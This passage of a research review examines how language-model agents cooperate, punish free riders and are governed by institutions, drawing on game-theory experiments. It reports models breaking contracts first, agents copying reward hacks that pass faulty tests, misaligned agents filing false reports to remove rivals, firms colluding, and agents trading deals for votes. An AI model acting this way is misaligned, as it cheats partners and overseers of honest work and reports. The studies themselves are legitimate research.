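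*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) introduces ContractSim, a simulation in which a customer and a supplier negotiate a contract and then carry it out over eleven weeks of alternating payments and deliveries. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol carried out 180 contracts in each role, with programmed partners. When the partner broke the contract first, the models broke it in return 89.5 to 100 percent of the time, but some were slow to do so. As a supplier, Claude Opus 5 lost an average of 19.6 units of money to customers who never paid, while GPT-5.6 Sol lost nothing.

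The same models broke the contract first in 16 to 90 percent of games with a partner who complied as long as they did. The rate was highest for GPT-5.6 Sol as a customer, which typically withheld the final payment after all the goods had arrived. A supplier that has made its last delivery can no longer deter this by threatening to withhold goods.

The instructions had told the models only to maximize their own utility. When Sajja and colleagues told them not to break the contract first, or that they would deal with the same partner again, the rate fell to between 2.8 and 13.1 percent. If there is a future contract, the supplier again has something to withhold. Affonso also saw cooperation depend on future rounds in ten-round games. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten, although Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 percent of the time in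 the last round.

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran tournaments in which every match had a fixed chance of ending after each round. Two language models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, played against each other and ten classic strategies, starting with two copies of each. The tournaments had several phases, and after each phase, strategies that scored well gained copies and the others lost them.

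When matches had a 75 percent chance of ending after each round, GPT-4o mini cooperated in 95.7 percent of its moves and had died out by the third phase. Gemini cooperated in 2.2 percent and grew to 16 of the 24 players. A readiness to retaliate would not have saved GPT-4o mini. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger, which both answer defection with defection, died out too. The average match lasted only 1.3 rounds, so agents seldom had a later round in which to retaliate. Only Gemini and a version of tit-for-tat that defects first survived.

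Payne and Alloui-Cros ran a tournament in which each round had a 10 percent chance of being the last. GPT-4o mini cooperated 87.6 percent of the time and grew from two copies to three, while Gemini stayed at two. They ran each tournament only once, with models that are now old. More recent models may also tend to cooperate. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports a cooperative bias in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt.

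An agent that refuses a bad deal loses payoff if the deal was still better than none. William Press and Freeman Dyson showed in 2012 that a player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can extort its partner, for example by cooperating just often enough that its gain over mutual defection is always three times the partner's. A partner who always cooperates then earns about 1.9 points per round, and the extortionist earns about 3.7. If the partner refuses to cooperate, both fall to one point. Refusal is therefore a form of costly punishment, in which the partner gives up 0.9 points to lower the extortionist's payoff by 2.7. An agent trained never to give up payoff in order to lower someone else's would accept these terms indefinitely.

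In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested five small open models against extortionate and generous opponents over thirty rounds. Two of the three reasoning models cooperated more often with generous opponents, Qwen3-8B by 53 percentage points and a DeepSeek model by 33. Reminding Qwen3-8B that the best move for one round may not give the highest total widened its gap to 80 points. The two models trained mainly to follow instructions cooperated almost equally with both kinds of opponent, and one of them, Llama 3.1 8B, was 28 points more likely to cooperate after a betrayal than after mutual cooperation. Ordinary training for helpfulness may thus leave some models unable to resist extortion even before anyone trains them against spite.

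### Why withdrawal works badly in groups

In the four-player game, a member who withholds 20 tokens costs each of the others eight. If A does this to punish D for free riding, two thirds of the damage falls on B and C, who contributed everything. It also doesn't deter D, who earns 36 tokens that round, more than the 32 of full cooperation. D earns less than 32 only if at least two of the three contributors withhold their tokens.

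Withdrawal is still tempting because it raises A's own earnings by 12 tokens, while imposing a fine lowers them. Withdrawal also spreads. Suppose A contributes only if all three others did in the previous round, B only if at least two did, and C only if at least one did. Everyone but D contributes in the first round. A stops in the second round because only two others contributed in the first. B stops in the third because only C, among the others, contributed in the second, and C stops in the fourth because no one else contributed in the third.

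| Round | Contributors | A earns | B earns | C earns | D earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | 24 | 24 | 24 | 44 |
| 2 | B, C | 36 | 16 | 16 | 36 |
| 3 | C | 28 | 28 | 8 | 28 |
| 4 | None | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | | 108 | 88 | 68 | 128 |
| Total if A fines D in round 1 and D then contributes | | 115 | 120 | 120 | 125 |

The most loyal member loses the most. D ends with 128 tokens, the same as four rounds of full cooperation would have paid, so free riding would leave D worse off only in a longer game. All three contributors do better if A spends five tokens to fine D in the first round and D responds by contributing, though real free riders usually respond less fully.

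Cooperation among language models may break down in a similar way. When Li and Shirado mixed GPT-4o agents with o1 agents that free rode on them, the GPT-4o agents contributed less. Better memory may not help, since agents have to remember past free riding to withdraw in response to it. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that longer recall can weaken language-model agents' intention to cooperate in repeated games, including a three-player public goods game.

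In *The Subtle Art of Defection*, Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025) put an agent instructed to behave uncooperatively among four that shared a resource such as a fishery. With GPT-4.1 mini, fully cooperative groups kept the resource going for all twelve rounds, while groups with one uncooperative agent lasted 5.2 rounds on average. The uncooperative behaviors included greed, threats, deception and hoarding out of panic.

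Kulshreshtha and colleagues also counted punishment as uncooperative, and called it "spite theory". They defined it as harming those who break rules or compete with the agent, even if doing so leaves the agent worse off. Of the six behaviors, it destabilized groups least, because it began only when others overused the resource. The other agents were mostly cooperative, so the experiment doesn't show that a punisher could have saved a group from a greedy member. But a developer who trained away every behavior on this list would remove norm enforcement along with greed.

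Excluding D from the pot is even more precise than a fine. If each token still pays 0.4 to every remaining member, A, B and C earn 24 tokens each with or without D, while D drops from 44 to 20 and would have earned more by contributing. Exclusion requires someone who can shut D out, such as a platform or institution, and members who are willing to support it. An agent trained to avoid all harm to others might refuse to vote for it.

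### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents may also copy misconduct that does not hurt them. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems that each had a faulty test that correct code failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

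When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, with each piece labeled as accepted or rejected. When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94 percent of agents cheated, compared with 4 percent when it contained only honest work. In networks of 256 agents with no labels, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. Results varied by model, and Claude Opus 5.5 followed the rule every time.

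Rejecting a cheat did little to stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record copied the behavior. Every honest solution failed the faulty test, so even a rejected cheat showed other agents how to pass. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would work better.

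Neither the reviewer nor a teammate could fine the cheater or remove it from the team, and the agents who copied the cheat faced no stated penalty. The experiment therefore tested disapproval, not punishment. The closest thing to a sanction was an added line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater. Copying fell from 96 to 68 percent, but the effect of the penalty alone is unknown because the line also reported the reversal. Unlike free riding, cheating also did not reduce teammates' payoffs.

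Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating more, provided they came early. When the record showed one cheater and had no label, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Once the record had labeled the cheat as accepted, 82 percent still cheated after a warning. A warning is easy to give and harms nobody, so agents that would never punish could still give one. But it is unlikely to have the same effect on free riders, who already know they are breaking the norm and profit from it.

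### What less retaliation would gain

Punishment protects a group only if the punished agent accepts it. Suppose A fines D, D fines A the same amount in return, and both keep spending five tokens on fines every round. Each pays five tokens and loses fifteen to the other's fine, so the group loses 40 tokens per round. Full cooperation earns the group 48 tokens more than no cooperation, so this feud would use up most of the benefit even if everyone kept contributing. Agents that never retaliated would avoid that loss.

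Language models may gain little from losing the ability to punish, since the agents in Teo's experiments almost never retaliated. Those agents would also have lost little, because fines did not raise their contributions. Training against spite would be more harmful for models that use fines well and more helpful for models that feud.

The case for less retaliation is stronger when agents can do serious damage. A fight between AI systems that control large resources could destroy far more than the difference between a good deal and a bad one, and it could start without either side cheating. If the training removed only the wish to harm, an agent could still refuse to deal, defend itself and punish when it expected a benefit, but deterrence would be weaker in last rounds and against strangers.

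Developers could also reduce the damage from threats without making an agent readier to retaliate. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) tests giving agents a decoy goal. Suppose a competitor threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking a business unless the business's agent gives way. If the agent has a decoy goal of preventing the competitor from burning $100, and cares about it just as much, the competitor can threaten to do that instead. The agent may still give way, but if it refuses and the competitor carries out the threat, the business is unharmed.

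Oesterheld and colleagues built 101 scenarios and tested whether models from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generations responded to the two kinds of threat alike. Simple instructions worked poorly. Fine-tuning worked much better, as did a procedure that first translated the decoy threat into the ordinary one and then asked the model to respond. The method works only if the competitor believes that the agent cares about the burned money. It also does nothing about free riders, who make no threats and keep their tokens.

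## Can institutions do the punishing instead?

If agents will not accept a loss to punish free riders, an institution might punish them instead. People fund police forces so that nobody has to confront a cheat alone, and agents could similarly rely on a fund, a manager or a program. But members still have to join the institution, pay for it and often report what has happened, so it replaces only part of the willingness to punish.

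### Moving to a group with fines

The 2006 experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach, which researchers later adapted for language models, tested whether people would choose to join a group with sanctions. *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas* (Gürerk, 2007) reports the experiment and three follow-ups. In each of 30 rounds, 84 participants chose between a group whose members could fine or reward one another and a group without sanctions. Participants each earned 52 tokens per round if everyone in their group contributed fully and nobody paid for fines, and 40 if nobody contributed.

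| | Group with fines and rewards | Group without |
|---|---|---|
| Share of participants, first round | 36.9% | 63.1% |
| Average contribution out of 20, first round | 12.7 | 7.3 |
| Average earnings, first round | 38.1 | 44.4 |
| Share of participants, last round | 92.9% | 7.1% |
| Average contribution out of 20, last round | 19.4 | 0 |

Most people avoided the group with fines at first. In the first round, a free rider earned 30.2 tokens in that group and 49.7 in the group without fines. But contributions in the group without fines soon collapsed. From round five, its free riders earned less than high contributors in the group with fines, and people moved to the group with fines. About 80 percent of those who moved contributed more than they had the round before, and 27 percent went from contributing nothing to contributing everything.

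The institution in this experiment depended on members who chose to punish, because it allowed fines but did not impose them itself. In the first round, about 13 percent of all participants joined the group with fines, contributed at least 15 tokens and paid to fine low contributors. Their fines made free riding unattractive before the group had anything to offer newcomers. Punishing later cost little because there was little free riding left to punish. In the last ten rounds, high contributors who punished earned 98.7 percent as much as those who did not. A population of agents might therefore sustain cooperation with only a minority of punishers, but if training made every agent unwilling to punish, none would start fining free riders.

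### Paying for punishment in advance

Pool punishment requires less of individual members. They pay a fee before anyone contributes, and a fund fines the free riders. For example, each member of the four-player game could pay two tokens into a fund, which would take six tokens from a free rider for every member who paid.

| What happens | Each payer earns | The other member earns |
|---|---|---|
| All four contribute and pay the fee | 30 | – |
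| D free rides; A, B and C contribute and pay | 22 | 26 |
| All four contribute; C does not pay | 30 | 32 |
| The same, and the fund fines C like a free rider | 30 | 14 |

The fund deters D, who would earn 30 tokens by contributing and paying the fee, but not C, who earns two tokens more than the others by leaving the fee to them. If B also stops paying, the fine on D falls to 12 tokens and D no longer loses by free riding. This is the second-order free-rider problem again, but it is easier to solve with a fund. When everyone contributes, nobody can tell which members would punish free riders. Fee payments are visible even when nobody misbehaves, so the fund can fine C for not paying, which makes C lose 18 tokens to save two.

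*Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* (Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues, 2010) modelled this in a population whose members copy whoever earns more. Members could contribute, free ride, pay into a fund that punishes free riders, punish free riders themselves, or stay out of the common project for a small safe income. When the fund was the only form of punishment, the population consisted of fund supporters only a seventh of the time if those who did not pay into it went unfined, but practically all the time if they were fined. When both forms of punishment were available, peer punishment won unless those who failed to punish were fined, in which case the fund won.

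This stability requires members to pay the fee even when nobody misbehaves, whereas peer punishment costs nothing once free riding has stopped. In the four-player game, the fees take eight of the 48 tokens that the group gains from full cooperation. In the main simulations of Sigmund and colleagues, the fee took 0.7 of the two units that each member earned from full cooperation.

These results also depended on people being able to opt out. When everyone in the model had to take part, free riders took over. When people could opt out, free riding became unprofitable once few contributors were left to exploit, so people withdrew and took the safe income instead. Contributors could then start again in small groups. Agents that share a computer system may not be able to opt out.

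In *Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders*, Perc (2012) placed the population on a grid, where each member interacts with its neighbors, and found that the fund could be stable without an option to leave. Perc also tracked whether the fees covered the cost of punishing every offender. The outcome depended on whether the fine for not paying the fee exceeded the fee. With a fee of one unit, and a fine for non-payers set at half the fine for free riders, the threshold is a fine of two units on free riders. At 1.99, contributors who did not pay the fee displaced those who did and the fund ran out of money, while at 2.01 the payers displaced the non-payers.

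Free riders were a smaller threat to the fund. Under favorable conditions, up to half the population could free ride while the fees still covered the cost of punishing them. Once the non-payers were gone, nobody could gain by contributing and skipping the fee. Perc attributes the sharpness of the change to the simplifying assumption that payers support the fund whatever the others do.

These models matter for anti-spite training because they give an agent a selfish reason to pay. Sigmund and colleagues stress that the members in their model need no concern for others and no preference for fairness. An agent without spite could support the fund simply because not paying costs more. But the models don't cover who collects the fees and imposes the fines, or funds that fine contributors, like the ones in Salahshour's simulations.

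People behave much as the model predicts. *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment* (Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski, 2012) reports an experiment in which groups of five played a public goods game. Players could pay €0.50 in advance for a "police" fund, or €0.50 for each free rider they punished afterwards. Either payment cost the free rider €1. After ten rounds, the rules changed so that contributors who did not pay to punish received the same fine as free riders.

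In the eight groups that had both options, peer punishment then fell almost to zero. On average, a majority of members paid for the police in 87.5 percent of the last ten rounds. In six groups that had only the police, few people paid for it before the change and most did afterwards. Free riding fell, but earnings also fell by about a third. With full contribution, each player earned €1.05, or €0.55 after the fee, not much more than the €0.40 a player got for staying out.

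Traulsen and colleagues note that these groups would have earned more by going back to peer punishment, but once everyone was paying, any member who stopped would have been fined. The rule change came after round ten in every group, so experience with the game may explain part of the shift. The fee was also set high to match the model, and a real institution could cost much less.

### Programs and managers

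A program can impose fines without any agent choosing to harm another. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested one in a simulated market where two language models ran competing firms and decided how much of two products to make. Without oversight, such firms often collude by each taking over one product. The program checked the public record of quantities and prices for this pattern. It first warned a firm, then fined it, then suspended it, and lifted the penalties when the firm's behavior improved.

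Severe collusion occurred in 50 percent of 90 runs without the program and in 5.6 percent with it. Instructions that only prohibited collusion did not reliably reduce it. Moderate collusion remained common, as the average collusion score fell only from 3.1 to 1.8 on a scale from zero to four. The firms also received a notice each round about their status and how to recover, so reminders as well as fines may have contributed to the reduction.

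Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues state a condition under which a selfish agent will comply:

p × S ≥ Δπ

Here p is the probability that a violation leads to a penalty, S is the expected loss from the penalty, and Δπ is the gain from the violation. In the four-player game, a program that catches half of all free riders has to fine each one it catches at least 24 tokens, twice what D gains by free riding. The condition doesn't depend on anyone's anger, so such a program would protect agents trained against spite as well as any others. But the program needs a record that shows the violation, and its designers must know beforehand what a violation looks like.

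Where that is difficult, a group could put one agent in charge. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested six language models in groups of five playing a public goods game. One member became the manager, who saw what each member contributed and could fine or reward them, both at a ratio of 3 to 1.

xAI's Grok 3 contributed something in 16 percent of its decisions without a manager and in 100 percent with one. But the groups with a manager could also talk, and Grok groups that could talk but had no manager reached 95 percent, so the manager may have added little. Mixed groups of models allow a fairer comparison because all of them could talk. Without a manager, cooperation was 9 to 19.5 percentage points lower in every mixed group that included Alibaba's Qwen Plus, the least cooperative model, and half a point lower in the group that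 did not.

The manager paid for each fine out of its own earnings, so the institution still depended on one agent's willingness to punish. GPT-4o was among the most reliable contributors, but as a manager it seldom used its powers, and its groups ranked fifth of six in earnings. Grok, a habitual free rider, managed well and relied on punishment. An agent trained never to harm others might, like GPT-4o, be a good group member but a weak manager.

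Paying the manager gives agents a reason to want the job. When the role came with a salary of five tokens a round, three models that had never offered private deals for votes began to do so, and two others made more such offers. Groups in which every agent ran on the same model never replaced their first elected manager in 27 elections. Seyedin and colleagues ran each setup only five times and report no measure of variation, so small differences between models mean little. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, lists accountable authority among seven principles for such institutions, and proposes running matched populations of agents under different arrangements to see which work.

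### Reports from other agents

An institution can also ask members to report violations and then decide what to do about them. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested this in three simulated environments, each with rules taken from real policies:

- In the social media environment, agents advertised products and competed for the votes of simulated users. The rules prohibited deceptive claims.
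- In the chatbot environment, pairs of agents answered the same request and simulated users chose the better answer. The rules prohibited harmful or misleading answers.
- In the fishery, agents shared a lake whose fish would run out if they caught too many. The rules required sustainable fishing and honest reporting.

Agents could report one another in any of the 15 rounds, and an agent that the platform removed earned nothing more. Half of the agents in each population were bad. Ye and Steinhardt made some of them bad by fine-tuning Qwen3-Next, an open model with 80 billion parameters, on harmful advice and insecure code, the kind of data that causes emergent misalignment. They made others bad by instructing them, for example, to win at all costs or to use reports as a weapon.

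The first rule removed any agent that another agent reported. In the social media and chatbot environments, the fine-tuned bad agents reported competitors who had done nothing wrong, although their training had not involved reporting. The platform removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. Some bad agents wrote in their reasoning that reporting a rival would eliminate competition. In the fishery, the same agents' reports were mostly accurate, probably because greedy fishing by others reduced their own catch. But agents instructed to win at all costs filed so many false reports there that the simulation collapsed within three rounds.

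Ye and Steinhardt then tried four improvements. The simplest had a small language model check each report. Under a stricter version, an agent whose report failed the check was itself removed. The other two gave each agent a reliability score, based on its past reports:

reliability = (2 + valid reports) / (3 + valid reports + false reports)

A new agent starts with a score of two thirds. The platform checks an agent's conduct only when the scores of the agents that reported it add up to at least two thirds, so one report from a newcomer is enough, while an agent with a record of false reports needs others to back it up. An agent could still protect its score by mixing true reports with false ones. With five of each, it would score 0.54. To counter this, the last rule makes each false report count more than the one before. If the first counts three times as much as a true report, the second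 six times and so on, the same agent scores 0.13.

The table shows how well each rule separated agents that broke the norms from agents that never did, when the bad agents were fine-tuned. A score of 1 means the rule did no better than removing agents at random.

| Rule | Social media | Chatbots | Fishery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove anyone reported | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Check each report first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
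| Also remove agents whose reports fail the check | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| Weigh reports by reliability | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| The same, with escalating penalties for false reports | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

The best rule produced half as many wrongful removals as the original at the same rate of correct removals. The version with escalating penalties came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of environment and type of bad agent. Removing false reporters worked best against agents instructed to abuse the system, but it did worse than chance among the chatbots because it also punished good agents for honest mistakes.

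Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that the simulations are simpler than real systems because every agent was either good or bad, removal was the only penalty, and no agent tried to fool the model that checked the reports.

### Will an agent that avoids harm report anyone?

Reporting requires less of an agent than fining, but it still leaves someone worse off. An agent that has learned never to harm others might not report, and even the best scoring rule does not work without reports.

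Reporting can also cost tokens. A earns no more once D is shut out, so paying even one token to report D leaves A worse off unless the threat of removal makes D contribute. A would rather leave the reporting to B or C. The rule that removed agents whose reports failed the check created a larger risk, since a reporter could lose all its later earnings over an honest mistake. Reliability scores are safer for honest agents because a rejected report only reduces the weight of later ones.

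Nobody appears to have trained an agent against spite, or against harm in general, and then measured whether it reports violations. Some related evidence comes from Ye and Steinhardt's early trials with the chatbots, in which good agents missed obvious violations because they concentrated on writing a good answer. The researchers then added a line to every agent's instructions suggesting that it consider whether its last opponent had broken a rule. The agents seem to have been inattentive rather than reluctant to report, and a reminder is an easy remedy for inattention.

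With this prompting, good agents filed accurate reports, even though the instructions said that a report could lead to a ban. That is encouraging, but the conditions favored reporting. Reporting did not reduce an agent's reward, targets did not learn who had reported them, and the instructions called reporting every agent's responsibility. In two of the environments, removing a competitor also helped the reporter. Agents might report less often if they had to give up some of their own reward.

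Institutions can make up for some reluctance by giving agents a reason to report. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) includes leniency and whistleblowing among the human methods that designers could adapt for AI systems. Leniency means a smaller penalty for a member of a conspiracy who exposes it, so it gives an honest bystander no reason to report. A bounty would give bystanders a reason, much like the points that Köster and colleagues gave for punishing rule-breakers, but it would also reward false reports that got past the check.

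Developers could also penalize an agent for harming others outside the rules while rewarding it for accurate reports to an institution. The training might not keep these two behaviors separate, but separating them may be easier than separating spite from direct punishment, because a report goes to a third party that can reject it and limit the penalty.

### Rewards, gossip, exit and contracts

Enforcement is only part of what an institution does. In *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a 2026 position paper for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues argue that safety researchers should test agents together with the institutions that govern them. They focus on sanctions but say that their claim is "not that agent societies need more punishment". They warn that punishment can cascade and that groups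 can fail to recover from it, so sanctions should be proportional and reversible, and agents should be able to understand why they receive them. By this standard, an institution fails if an agent keeps fining someone who has resumed contributing, even if contributions stay high.

Rewards are the obvious alternative, and language models already prefer them to fines. In the four-player game, A, B and C could pay D to contribute. Each would have to offer about four tokens, so that together they pay D slightly more than it gains by free riding. They would still end up with 28 tokens each instead of 24. But they would have to pay in every round, whereas a single fine might be enough. A, B and C would also have the same reason as D to refuse to contribute until they were paid.

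Rewards alone have a mixed record among people. In a follow-up by Gürerk, participants chose between a group with no sanctions and one that allowed only rewards. Contributions in the rewards group started fairly high and then declined, while a group that allowed only fines did as well as one that allowed both. Gürerk suggests that cooperators mostly rewarded people who were already cooperating. In another experiment, team leaders chose between rewards and fines. Almost all started with rewards, but most eventually switched to fines, and cooperation under rewards broke down completely. Perc, however, cites growing evidence that rewards may sustain cooperation as well as fines do and leave people with higher earnings. Which works better may depend on whether people can leave. Bravo and Squazzoni (2013), in *Exit, Punishment and Rewards in Commons Dilemmas*, found that punishment worked better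 on its own and rewards worked better when people could leave.

Gossip can replace fines among agents that seldom meet the same partner twice. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which one agent can give up c to provide another with a benefit of b. The two never meet again, and the giver needs help from someone else in the next round. After each encounter, the recipient posts a public message about what the giver did. If later partners help only those with a good record, an agent that helps gives up c now and receives b one round later. If it values the next round at a fraction γ of the present one, it does at least as well by helping as by refusing when γ × b is at least c. For example, if c is 1 and b is 5, γ has to be at least 0.2.

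Like Panchanathan and Boyd's shunners, an agent that refuses to help loses nothing and needs no spite. In tests with eight language models, gossip consistently increased cooperation, and agents gradually shut out those that never helped. The agents were also fairly resistant to false gossip, because they compared messages with their own experience.

The method has limits, some of which Zhu and colleagues prove. If the game has a known last round, selfish agents never help, just as selfish players never punish. Even without a last round, universal refusal remains a stable outcome, and it results if all recipients post untruthful messages. An agent that avoids all harm could cause a milder version of this problem by describing every partner kindly. Reputation also fails if an agent can return under a new name. Idowu and colleagues list such changeable identities among the unsolved problems,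 according to Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues.

Partner choice works only if members can keep free riders out. In the 2006 experiment, anyone could join either group, so cooperators in the group without fines could escape free riders only by moving to the group with fines. Where members control entry, they can leave or refuse a partner with little sacrifice. Guala (2010) argues that the institutions people develop rely on sanctions like these and also tend to turn dealings with a fixed end into open-ended ones.

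Contracts that a program enforces can protect cooperation in the last round, when neither reputation nor the threat to stop cooperating has much force. In Sajja and colleagues' simulations, GPT-5.6 Sol often withheld the final payment. A program could have held that money and released it once the goods arrived. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues describe proposals to include such "smart contracts" in the infrastructure for economies of AI agents, along with permanent identities and records that nobody can alter.

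A program can only enforce terms that it can check. It can check whether a payment or a file has arrived more easily than whether a report is accurate or an agent has done its share of a joint task. It will also enforce terms that have stopped making sense. In Niranjani and colleagues' experiment, the agents with evolved rules kept contributing to a pot that had begun to lose money. A strict contract would have required them to keep contributing unless it let them vote to change the terms.
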